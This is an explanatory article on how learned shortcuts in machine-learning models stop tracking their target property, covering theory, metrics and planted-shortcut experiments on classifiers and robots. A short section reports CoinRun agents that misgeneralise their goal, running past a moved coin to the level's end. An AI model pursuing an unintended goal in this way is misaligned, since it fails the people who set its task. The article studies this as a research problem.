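# Finding where learned shortcuts stop tracking the property they stand in for

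## What a learned shortcut is and what it means for it to stop working

Developers train a machine-learning model on inputs paired with the right outputs, such as photographs labelled with the name of the animal in each. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the right ones. The result is a decision rule, a mapping from every possible input to an output. The developers want this rule to respond to a target property, here the animal's species. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a cue that matches the target property in the training data but may not match it elsewhere. It gives right answers as long as the cue and the property occur together, and evaluators try to find where they no longer do.

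The usual example is a classifier that recognises cows by grass. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) present it as a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. Most training pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach. The example goes back to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which reports the results of running three photographs through a commercial image tagger. The tagger labelled a cow on a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For two pictures of cows by the sea, the top five labels did not include "cow", and the closest was "mammal". Three photographs are little evidence, but *SwordBench* (2026) describes a larger collection, with 45 kinds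 of animal in common and uncommon surroundings (polar bears on grass, for example). Models of the CLIP family, which match images to text, classify the animals in common surroundings decently and do markedly worse on those in uncommon surroundings.

### Which tests a shortcut passes

Developers normally split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other. This test is in-distribution, meaning that its inputs come from the same source as the training data. An out-of-distribution test uses inputs from a different source. Researchers should say what the difference is, because they use the term in more than one way. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some reserve it for classes that never occurred in training, while others include changes of style, context or domain. Under the narrower usage, a cow on a beach is not out-of-distribution if the training data included cows.

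*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses these two kinds of test to sort decision rules into nested classes. Its toy task is to tell pictures of stars from those of moons. In the training pictures, every star is at the top right or bottom left, every moon is at the top left or bottom right, and moons are smaller than stars.

| Class of rule | What the rule gets right | Example |
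|---|---|---|
| All decision rules | Possibly nothing | "Star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel |
| Rules that fit the training set | The training pictures | A lookup table of those pictures |
| Rules that also pass an in-distribution test | New pictures from the same source | Location of the object, or its number of white pixels |
| Rules that also pass out-of-distribution tests | Pictures from a source that differs | Shape of the object |

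A shortcut is a rule that passes the in-distribution test and fails out of distribution. A simple three-layer network learned to classify by location, and its performance fell to random guessing once Geirhos and colleagues controlled for location. No in-distribution test could have exposed this, because classifying by location, pixel count or shape gives the same answers there. Three of the same researchers add in *Shortcuts*, published in The Gradient, that location and shape are equally valid solutions under the training set-up, so there is no reason to expect a network to prefer shape.

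The last row of the table is less certain than it looks. The pixel-counting rule fails a test with randomised object sizes, but a location rule could still get every answer right. Passing one out-of-distribution test therefore rules out only the shortcuts that fail that test. The intended rule is also "in the eye of the beholder", as Geirhos and colleagues put it, so people have to decide which rule they wanted.

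### The validity range

The validity range of a shortcut is the set of inputs or conditions over which it gives the same answer as the target property, to a stated error rate. Formally, a set of conditions C lies in the validity range of a rule r for a target t if, for inputs x that arise under C, the probability that r(x) differs from t(x) is at most some tolerance ε. A claim that a shortcut works can be checked only if it specifies the rule, the target, the conditions and the tolerance, as in "the grass rule identifies cows in summer photographs from dairy farms with at most 2% error."

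Geirhos and colleagues cite a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well from that hospital's pneumonia rate. The rule's validity range is the original hospitals, for as long as their pneumonia rates don't change. If the task were to identify the hospital, the same token would be an excellent cue and not a shortcut.

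A failure region is a describable set of inputs on which the shortcut and the target property disagree and the model follows the shortcut. It can lie inside the validity range. Suppose one in fifty animals on a pasture is a camel. At a tolerance of 5%, the pasture is within the validity range of the grass rule, but the rule misclassifies every camel there.

### Cows, camels and a flattering test score

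The grass rule's answers fit in a small table.

| | On grass | On sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | "Cow" (right) | "Camel" (wrong) |
| Camel | "Cow" (wrong) | "Camel" (right) |

In a crossed case, such as a cow on sand or a camel on grass, the cue appears with the wrong value of the target property, so the shortcut and the intended rule predict different answers. A crossed test consists of such cases. If a share p of the photographs in a test is crossed, the grass rule scores 1 − p, or 98% when p is 0.02.

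*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) formalizes the case by giving each of the four cells a probability. Let s be the share of cows and m the chance that the background matches the animal. The probabilities are then ms (cow on grass), (1 − m)s (cow on sand), m(1 − s) (camel on sand) and (1 − m)(1 − s) (camel on grass). The two cells that the grass rule gets right add up to m whatever the value of s. The rule's accuracy therefore depends only on the share of crossed cases, 1 − m, so rebalancing the number of cows and camels does not reveal the problem.

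A better rule can score lower than the grass rule. Suppose a rule looks at the animal and errs on 5% of photographs regardless of background. It scores 95%, so a developer who picks the model with the best score picks the grass rule whenever p is below 0.05. Small test sets make this worse because they may contain no crossed cases. When p is 0.01, a random sample of 100 photographs has a 37% chance of containing none. The remedy is to report accuracy separately for each cell, because the grass rule scores 100% in two cells and 0% in the other two.

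Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, found this reversal of rank in a setting without pictures. Their models predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better at finding the lowest value of a mathematical function. Both algorithms use only the order of the values, so stretching the scale unevenly without changing the order doesn't affect their behaviour, but it changes many of the statistics that the models take as input. A model with access to all the statistics had an R² (the share of variation that a prediction accounts for) of 0.85 on the original functions and 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model restricted to statistics that stretching does not affect had an R² of 0.45 on both. An ordinary test, which uses only the original functions, therefore ranks the first model higher even though it does worse on the stretched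 ones.

### Why distance from the training data does not mark the boundary

An input's distance from the training data doesn't determine whether a shortcut works. The grass rule still correctly labels a cow in a meadow photographed from a drone through a fisheye lens, even though the picture may look like nothing in the training set. But it gives the wrong label to a camel in an ordinary snapshot of the same meadow. Evaluators therefore need to know what the model responds to, as well as how unusual an input is.

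Measuring distance inside the model has the same problem. A common method compares an input's activations, the numbers a network computes internally while processing it, with those from the training data. Suppose the activations of the grass classifier encode the background and little else. The camel on grass then produces nearly the same activations as the training images of cows, so its distance is close to zero even though the classifier gets it wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes the general point that such methods establish whether an input leads to unusual features, not whether it came from a different source, and that the learned features may not separate the two sources.

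A network can keep applying a learned rule even when the input is strange. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that label an abstract pattern "guitar" with high certainty, and a hilly landscape with no animals a "herd of grazing sheep".

A model can classify outliers well and do worse on inputs that appear normal. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on simulated radar images with heavy added noise. For one of their models, a distance test flagged 66% of the clean simulated images as outliers, yet the model classified 98.2% of those outliers correctly. The same model classified only 76.3% of the real radar images that passed the test correctly. Distance still carried some information within the real images, since accuracy fell to 52.2% on the ones the test flagged.

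Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, make the best case for using distance from the training data as a warning signal. Their models have to tell program code with a security flaw from the repaired version of the same code, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. When they sorted test cases by distance, accuracy fell from 83.4% in the nearest tenth to 47.9% in the farthest. Distance is therefore a useful warning signal on average, but it is much weaker for a single case. AUROC, a standard measure, is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Their best distance score told unfamiliar code from familiar code with an AUROC of 0.739, but distance ranked the classifier's errors above its correct answers with an AUROC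 of only 0.593.

The kind of change also mattered. Code with flaws disclosed later than the training examples lay farthest away, at a mean distance of 0.705, but accuracy on it was 57.4%, compared with 51.7% on code from unfamiliar software projects, which lay nearer, at about 0.65. Ievtushenko and colleagues attribute the difference to the repaired code from unfamiliar projects being closer to the centre of the flawed training examples than to the centre of the repaired ones, a problem similar to that of the camel on grass.

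### Correlation, use and failure

Three claims about a shortcut need separate evidence: that the cue correlates with the label in training, that the model uses the cue, and that the model fails in deployment. People often conflate these claims when they discuss shortcuts.

A correlation can be measured in the data, but that doesn't show that a model uses it. In *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Training Dynamics*, Murali, Puli and colleagues write that "not all spurious correlations are shortcuts". *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports experiments with five correlations planted in sound recordings, of which the models used four as shortcuts. A model that uses a shortcut doesn't necessarily fail, either. A classifier that identifies cows by the grass around them may work for years if it is only used on a dairy farm.

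People most often go wrong when they infer from a model's failure that it used a particular shortcut. Beery and colleagues also ran an experiment with images from automatic wildlife cameras at 20 fixed locations. Their classifier erred on 19.06% of images from locations it had seen in training and on 41.04% from new locations. It clearly does worse at new locations, but the experiment doesn't establish why. The background is an obvious possible cause, yet when they cropped the images to the animal, the error rates were 8.14% and 19.56%, a proportional increase that was, if anything, larger. Crops still contain a little background, though, and lighting and camera position also differ between sites.

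The direction of the errors is better evidence. Gavrikov, Ghanem and Eldesokey (2026), in *CounterCount*, showed 16 vision-language models pictures with an unusual number of some body part, such as a rabbit with four ears. Average accuracy was 91.6% on normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, and most of the wrong answers gave the usual number. People scored 97.5% on the altered pictures, so the changes were visible. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) uses the same idea to score robots that follow verbal instructions. If task A always came with visual cue A in training, and task B with cue B, the test pairs the instruction for A with cue B, and the instruction for B with cue A. The shortcut rate is the share of test episodes in which the robot attempts the task the cue suggests. An episode in which the robot attempts the right task but drops the object is a failure, but it does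 not count toward the shortcut rate.

Evidence can also come from inside the model. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a property, such as an animal's species. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model's output depends on it. For example, Gavrikov and colleagues found that activations partly contained the visual evidence for the right count even though the models underused it.

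### A disputed definition

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) write in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut, and they distinguish three existing approaches. The first, used by Geirhos and colleagues, defines a shortcut as a feature that gives high accuracy in-distribution but fails under a shift. The second requires the feature's correlation with the label to be non-causal. The third counts a feature as a shortcut if tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the input can disrupt it. Grass is a shortcut under the first two definitions but not necessarily under the third, because turning a meadow into a beach is not a tiny change.

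Their own definition is comparative. A feature is a shortcut only relative to another feature and for a given model, and the test uses pairs of inputs on which the two features conflict. For each set of pairs they compute a score S, the average of (1 if the model gives both inputs the same output, otherwise 0) minus (1 if the true labels are the same, otherwise 0). Applied to the grass rule, it works like this:

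- Pairs with the same animal on different backgrounds: the outputs differ and the labels agree, so S is 0 − 1 = −1.
- Pairs with different animals on the same background: the outputs agree and the labels differ, so S is 1 − 0 = 1.

Background is a shortcut relative to animal if the first score is lower than the second. The shortcut bias is half the difference between the two scores, which here is 1, the maximum. A model that always identifies the animal correctly scores 0 on both sets and has no bias.

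This measures use of the cue directly, on cases where the cue and the target disagree, but it is very broad. Li and colleagues prove that if a fully correct feature exists, any model whose accuracy lies strictly between 0 and 1 has some shortcut relative to that feature. Ordinary mistakes then count as shortcut learning even if nobody can describe the cue behind them, which gives an evaluator little help in deciding what to test next.

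Tanaka and colleagues use a narrower definition. They split the input into a core part and a spurious part, where the spurious part adds information about the target, beyond what the core part provides, in training but not in deployment. Read strictly, this excludes the cow example, because in a clear photograph the animal alone determines the label and the grass adds no information, even in training. Yet *Don’t blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* reports that models with standard training take the shortcut even when the stable feature fully determines the label. A definition based on the rule the model follows, rather than on the information in the data, covers such cases.

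## Theory of when a shortcut is learned and when it fails

*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) distinguishes between correlation, use and failure in a model with only two inputs and a label. The model is simple enough that the conditions for learning the shortcut, and for failing because of it, can be worked out by hand.

### Two signals and one label

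Each case has a label Y, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance (say, cow or camel). The classifier receives two inputs that are also +1 or −1. The invariant signal Z, such as the apparent shape of the animal, agrees with the label equally often everywhere. The shortcut S, such as the background, agrees with the label more often in some sources of data than in others. Li calls these sources families, and they could be farms or hospitals. The probabilities of agreement are:

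- P(Z = Y) = (1 + γ)/2
- P(S = Y) = (1 + ρ)/2

γ and ρ are each a signal's correlation with the label. At 1 the signal always agrees with the label, at 0 it agrees half the time, and at −1 it always disagrees. Training ρ is the average over the families in the training data, and test ρ is the value in the family where somebody later uses the model. Li assumes that Z and S err independently.

The classifier outputs the sign of w_Z·Z + w_S·S. If both weights are positive, the output matches both signals when they agree and the signal with the larger weight when they disagree. The classifier therefore follows either the invariant rule (output Z) or the shortcut rule (output S).

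Training chooses the weights that minimise the logistic loss plus a ridge penalty. The logistic loss on one case is ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the score multiplied by the label. This loss keeps falling as the margin grows, even when the score already has the correct sign, so training favours confident scores as well as correct ones. The ridge penalty, (λ/2)(w_Z² + w_S²), discourages large weights.

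### A perfect signal: weight on the shortcut but no errors

Suppose first that γ = 1, so Z always equals the label. The margin is then u = w_Z + w_S when the shortcut is right and v = w_Z − w_S when it is wrong. In terms of u and v, training minimises

(1 + ρ)/2 · ℓ(u) + (1 − ρ)/2 · ℓ(v) + (λ/4)(u² + v²).

No term contains both u and v, so the best value of each doesn't depend on the other. Both best values are positive, because a small increase from zero lowers the loss and adds almost no penalty. If training ρ is positive, the loss on u has more weight than the loss on v, so the best u is larger. Since w_S = (u − v)/2 and w_Z = (u + v)/2, it follows that 0 < w_S < w_Z.

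The classifier thus gives the shortcut some weight but still outputs Z, and it makes no errors in any family. For example, with a training ρ of 0.80 and λ = 0.1, the weights are about 1.36 for Z and 0.69 for S. A cow on grass scores 2.05 and a cow on sand scores 0.67, so the sand makes the classifier less confident, but it still answers "cow". The weight on S means that the background affects the score, but an evaluator who predicted errors from that weight would be wrong.

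### A noisy signal: the switch to the shortcut

Now suppose Z is sometimes wrong. In Li's worked example, γ = 0.55 and the training ρ is 0.80, so Z is right in 77.5% of training cases and S in 90%. Multiplying the probabilities that each is right or wrong gives the frequencies of the four kinds of case.

| Which signals are right | Share of training cases | Invariant rule | Shortcut rule |
|---|---|---|---|
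| Both | 69.75% | Right | Right |
| Only the invariant signal | 7.75% | Right | Wrong |
| Only the shortcut | 20.25% | Wrong | Right |
| Neither | 2.25% | Wrong | Wrong |

The two rules differ only on examples where exactly one signal is right. The shortcut alone is right on 20.25% of all examples, and the other signal alone is right on 7.75%. In general, the difference between these shares is (ρ − γ)/2.

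This comparison covers two fixed rules, while training can choose any pair of weights. Li closes the gap by swapping the weights. The swap doesn't affect the ridge penalty, or the loss on cases where the signals agree, because both depend on the weights symmetrically. On the remaining cases, the loss before the swap minus the loss after it is

(ρ − γ)/2 · (w_Z − w_S).

If training ρ exceeds γ, swapping the two weights lowers the objective whenever w_Z is larger than w_S. The weights can't be equal at the optimum either, because at w_Z = w_S the objective still falls as weight moves from Z to S. The trained classifier therefore outputs S on every input. If training ρ is below γ, then by the same argument the classifier learns the invariant rule. The strength of the ridge penalty doesn't affect this threshold.

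### When the switch costs accuracy

In a test family, the shortcut rule is wrong in (1 − test ρ)/2 of cases and the invariant rule in (1 − γ)/2. The shortcut's extra error is therefore (γ − test ρ)/2, which is positive only if test ρ is below γ. The table below gives the error rates for the worked case. The shortcut loses its advantage when test ρ is 0.55 and does no better than chance when test ρ is 0.

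| Data | ρ | Shortcut rule | Invariant rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.80 | 10% | 22.5% |
| Test, slightly weaker correlation | 0.70 | 15% | 22.5% |
| Test, equal reliability | 0.55 | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Test, no correlation | 0 | 50% | 22.5% |
| Test, reversed correlation | −0.30 | 65% | 22.5% |

The same trained classifier does much worse than the invariant rule when the test ρ is −0.30 but better when it is 0.70, so a shortcut is not always a defect. Removing the background from the second family's photographs would raise the error rate from 15% to 22.5%.

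Like the grass rule, the shortcut makes all its errors on crossed cases, where the invariant rule is wrong only 22.5% of the time. If the crossed cases matter most, as with sick patients whose scans look like those from a healthy ward, a developer may reasonably accept the invariant rule's higher average error.

The table also helps determine the shortcut's validity range. For a tolerance ε, the shortcut is valid wherever test ρ is at least 1 − 2ε. At a tolerance of 20%, the limit is 0.60, so the family at 0.70 is within the range. The invariant rule, with its 22.5% error, exceeds that tolerance everywhere. The boundary for the shortcut being accurate enough differs from the boundary for it beating the invariant rule.

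### Why in-distribution accuracy cannot locate the boundary

An in-distribution test of Li's classifier gives 90% accuracy, because that figure depends only on training ρ. It would be the same whether the developer was about to use the model at a test ρ of 0.70 or −0.30. More data from the training source doesn't help, because it makes the developer surer of a choice of rule that may be wrong for the test family. Li shows that when a developer picks between the two rules by their error on n training cases, the chance of picking the shortcut is at least 1 − exp(−nΔ²/8), where Δ is training ρ minus γ. In the worked case, the chance is at least 54% with 100 cases and at least 99% with 600.

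Different rules may score the same in-distribution in practice too, as with the stars and moons. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. Arbitrary details, such as the random starting weights, then determine which model the developer gets.

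The simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long an infection lasts. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 days, so early case counts fit both pairs equally well. But under the standard epidemic model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and under 5% with the second.

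D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated copies, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

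Their language experiment is more relevant to shortcuts because it measures reliance on a named cue. They pretrained BERT, an early language model, 5 times, then further trained each result 20 separate times, producing 100 versions. The task was to decide which person a pronoun refers to, and the possible cue was the link between gender and occupation. All the versions scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the ordinary test, but the correlation between a version's gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The rank correlation between this reliance and test accuracy was 0.08, with a confidence interval that included zero. A developer who picked the most accurate version would therefore have learned almost nothing about how much it relied on gender.

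D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural failure, where the best model for the training data has to use the cue. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink surgeons use to mark suspicious lesions. The ink may reflect things the doctor knew that the photograph doesn't show, so a classifier that ignored it would be less accurate in training. Li's noisy case is structural in this sense. It can't exhibit underspecification, because its objective has a single minimum and every training run ends with the same weights.

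Later work on language models suggests that seeds matter less in some respects. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained 45 new models, with nine seeds at each of five sizes, and found highly consistent training dynamics apart from some outlier runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of models with different seeds. The probabilities first converged, then diverged, and slowly converged again only in larger models. Agreement lagged for rare words and content words compared with frequent words and function words. But two models can behave similarly on average and still treat crossed cases differently, since crossed cases may be rare.

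### Simple cues can displace better ones

In the common case where the animal in a photograph is clear, γ is close to 1 and Li's model predicts no errors from the background, yet real classifiers make them. Part of the explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules even when a more complex rule would do better.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the classes as well as the feature allows. In its example of telling white swans from bears, a boundary based on colour needs only one straight piece and fails only on polar bears, while one based on shape is more complicated but makes almost no mistakes.

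In an experiment by Shah and colleagues, a simple feature could predict 95% of labels, and several complex features could each predict 100%. Networks trained on the complex features alone reached 100% accuracy, so they could learn them. When the simple feature was also present, accuracy was about 95%. Shuffling the simple feature between test cases, which broke its link with the label, reduced accuracy to about 50%, which is chance level, so the networks were relying on that feature alone.

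In Li's terms, the simple feature has a ρ of 0.90 and the complex ones have a γ of 1. His perfect-signal result would predict no errors, but the networks made errors 5% of the time. Li's assumption that both signals are equally easy to use does not hold here. In his model, a single weight is enough to use either one.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that a small non-linear network can learn a shortcut instead of the true signal. The label depends on whether two binary inputs differ. Neither input alone carries information about the label, so the network has to combine them. A third input is a shortcut that agrees with the label in all but a share λ of cases. The weights on the shortcut grow exponentially at the start of training. The network soon classifies most cases with a large margin, and such cases contribute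 little to further training, so the weights for the true signal hardly grow. If λ shrinks fast enough as the number of inputs increases, accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut is right and 0% where it is wrong, even with enough data to learn the true signal if the shortcut were absent.

The result requires a nearly perfect shortcut. For a fixed λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true signal, though it also keeps the shortcut. Li and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the two-signal model) observed a similar order on coloured digits, where the network learned colour quickly and the digit became dominant only later. Adding noise to the images increased shortcut bias, while smaller batches, which make the training steps noisier, reduced it. The rule a developer ends up with can therefore depend on when training stops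 and on settings unrelated to the task.

Simplicity bias may also be less absolute than the early experiments suggested. Shah and colleagues joined pictures of handwritten digits to pictures of cars and trucks, and none of their networks used the vehicle half, even though one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a method that, on the same task, finds networks that attend to the vehicles. The original result describes what ordinary training finds, and networks can learn more than that.

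### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a cue. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily a model can extract the cue from the input. A cue can be more available because it is simple or because it is large, as when the background covers more of a photograph than the animal in it.

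They generated data in which they could adjust a cue's predictivity and availability independently. They made a cue more available by multiplying its values by a larger number, and less available by passing it through random non-linear layers that a model would have to undo. Because some reliance on a correlated cue is justified, they compared a trained model's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically best classifier. Networks sometimes relied too much on a cue with 85% predictivity when the data also contained one with 90%, provided that the less predictive cue was amplified enough (64 times in one experiment). This bias was larger in deeper networks and small in linear models.

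Hermann and colleagues also derive a formula for how predictivity and amplification trade off in a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a standard non-linear kind. Let a be a cue's amplification, and let μ be the distance of its average from zero in standard deviations, which increases with predictivity. The network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product a·μ. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a μ of 1.28 and one of 85% to 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the less predictive cue once that cue has more than about 1.24 times the other's amplification. The formula predicts which cue the network is more sensitive to, but gives little information about how large the difference is. It relies on several approximations, and the two cues have equal values for the first eight derivatives of the sensitivity measure, differing only at the ninth.

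The effect also appears in photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of birds in which the bird indicated the label 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on crossed pictures fell much further than it would for the best possible classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour restored some of that accuracy. Neither change affects how well the background predicts the label, so correlation alone can't explain the classifier's behaviour.

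A toy model in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) adds availability to a set-up very close to Li's. The core signal always agrees with the label and has strength β_c. The shortcut has strength β_s and correlation ρ with the label, and it dominates learning if β_s·ρ > β_c. At equal strengths this would require ρ above 1, which is impossible, so the model is consistent with Li's perfect-signal result. If the shortcut is twice as strong, it dominates once ρ exceeds 0.5, meaning that it agrees with the label in more than 75% of cases. The condition describes the course of learning in a linear model, so it need not conflict with the low bias that Hermann and colleagues found in linear models after training.

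A shortcut's availability and its correlation with the label are harder to separate in real data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that measured availability rises with this correlation. It also describes a shortcut that the model at first learned more slowly than the true label, but that eventually matched the model's outputs better than the label did. The availability score ranked this shortcut below the true label, so an evaluator who screened only for cues that a model learns early would have missed it.

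### How the amount of data changes the result

In Li's noisy case, more training data makes the shortcut rule more certain. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes conditions under which more data has the opposite effect. It treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. Describing the labels with a given rule takes L + N·D bits, where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the rule predicts imperfectly.

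A shortcut with a small L wins when data is scarce. If a robust rule predicts better, it takes over once

N > (L_robust − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_robust).

If the robust rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.1 bits per label, it gives a shorter total description above 10,000 examples. Above some larger number of examples, a still more complex rule can give an even shorter one, because it identifies each input's source and uses that source's correlations. The pneumonia classifier that identified the hospital followed a rule of this kind.

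Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a simple colour cue and a set of watermarks that a network would have to memorise. They report that the networks moved between cues in the order the theory predicts. This doesn't contradict Li, because in both accounts a network with enough data learns the rule that predicts best in training. In Li's noisy case, that rule is the shortcut. A developer therefore can't tell whether more data will help without knowing how well each candidate rule predicts that data.

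### What the two-signal model leaves out

Li presents the model as a minimal case and warns against applying it far outside its assumptions. Its binary inputs remove differences in availability, which matter a great deal in networks. Its linear form is not a limitation here, because the best rule for two binary signals that err independently is itself linear. The best rule is no longer linear when the invariant signal lies in a combination of inputs, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's network.

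The assumption of independent errors matters less for the threshold than it might seem, because however the errors overlap, the share of cases where only S is right minus the share where only Z is right equals the difference between their accuracies, (ρ − γ)/2. But overlap affects what a model can learn from crossed cases. In the worked case, Z is right in 77.5% of the training cases where the shortcut is wrong. If both signals failed on the same blurred photographs, Z could be wrong in all of those cases, and a developer would have no training examples in which the animal's shape points to the right label and the background to the wrong one.

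Averaging over families also discards information. Training on two farms that both have a ρ of 0.80 produces the same classifier as training on one farm at 1.00 and another at 0.60, but a developer could learn only from the second pair that the correlation varies from place to place.

The most serious practical limit is that the boundary depends on test ρ, which the training data does not contain. Experimenters who plant a shortcut can set its correlation. In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026), raising it from 0.5 to 1.0 reduced accuracy on clean images from 78.2% to 10.2%. Everyone else has to estimate test ρ from labelled cases in the new setting. With 100 such cases, the standard error on the rate of agreement is about four percentage points. That is barely precise enough to distinguish 77.5% agreement, where the shortcut and the invariant rule tie in the worked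 case, from 85%, where the shortcut is clearly better. An estimate can also go out of date, particularly if developers use the model's scores to train another system, because that training can weaken the correlation.

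## Controlled experiments with planted shortcuts

Developers rarely know in advance which cue a model will learn or how often relying on that cue will cause errors. Experimenters can avoid both problems by planting a shortcut. They choose a cue, make it match the target property in the training data, train a model, and test it on cases where the cue and the property don't match.

### How the design works

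Suppose an experimenter pastes animals onto backgrounds so that 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. She trains one classifier on these pictures and another on the same animals with the backgrounds assigned at random. The two training sets differ only in how they pair animals with backgrounds. If the first classifier reliably does worse than the second on pictures of cows on sand, the pairing caused the difference. She needs to train each classifier several times, because the random seed alone can change how much a model relies on a cue.

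A researcher can then repeat the experiment with the cue paired with the label in 60%, 80% and 100% of training examples, and plot failure against cue strength. She can also hold the pairing fixed and vary other factors, such as the size of the background, the amount of data or the type of model.

In a crossed case, the cue points to the wrong answer, and the combination of cue and object is also rare or new to the model. A model that has never seen a cow on sand might do badly because the picture is unfamiliar, even if it doesn't treat sand as a sign of a camel.

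### Worst-group accuracy and the shortcut rate

To compute worst-group accuracy, evaluators sort the test cases into groups by label and cue, measure accuracy in each group, and report the lowest. The grass rule scores 0% on this measure, however high its average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy doesn't depend on how common the crossed cases are, as long as each group is large enough to measure. But it doesn't show why the model failed.

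In a crossed episode, a robot can complete the instructed task, attempt the task the cue suggests, or do neither. The shortcut rate is the share of all crossed episodes in which it attempts the task the cue suggests. A robot that only grasps at empty air and one that always carries out the cue's task both have a success rate of 0%, but the first has a shortcut rate of 0% and the second has a rate of 100%. Because the rate is measured over all crossed episodes, not just failures, a robot that rarely fails can't have a high shortcut rate.

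The measure is less informative when there are only two possible answers, because every wrong answer to a crossed picture is then the one the cue suggests. A classifier that guesses at random has a shortcut rate of 50%, so the experimenter needs the comparison model trained without the correlation.

### CoinRun

The best-known early example with an agent uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels with the coin always at the far right end. When they moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carry over to the new levels but serve a different goal from the intended one. An agent that fell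 into a pit would instead have failed for lack of skill. Agents ran past the coin much less often when the researchers placed it at random in a small share of the training levels.

Moving the coin showed that the agents weren't simply heading for it, but not what they were responding to instead. Running to the right and looking for the end of the level lead to much the same behaviour in these levels, so an experimenter would also have to vary the two independently.

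### Robots that follow the camera angle

*When Listening Becomes Easier* applies the design to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. In the main simulation, the robot learns two tasks that involve a bowl in different places. During training, each task has its own camera viewpoint. The crossed test swaps the viewpoints, and an episode counts towards the shortcut rate if the gripper is nearer the wrong bowl location when it first closes. The table gives averages over three training runs with the largest difference in viewpoint. The last column is 100% minus the success and shortcut rates.

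| Model | Success with training pairs | Success when crossed | Shortcut rate | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| SmolVLA-VLM (action component not pretrained) | 34% | 4% | 17% | 79% |
| SmolVLA-V1 (older vision-language component) | 37% | 4% | 45% | 51% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

SmolVLA and π0 both do badly on crossed episodes, but they fail in different ways that success rates alone don't show. π0 goes to the wrong bowl almost every time, while SmolVLA never does. SmolVLA seems to have trouble carrying out the right task from an unfamiliar viewpoint.

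The average shortcut rate of 17% for SmolVLA-VLM has a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Three runs with rates of 0%, 0% and about 50% would produce those figures, so the average may not describe any actual run.

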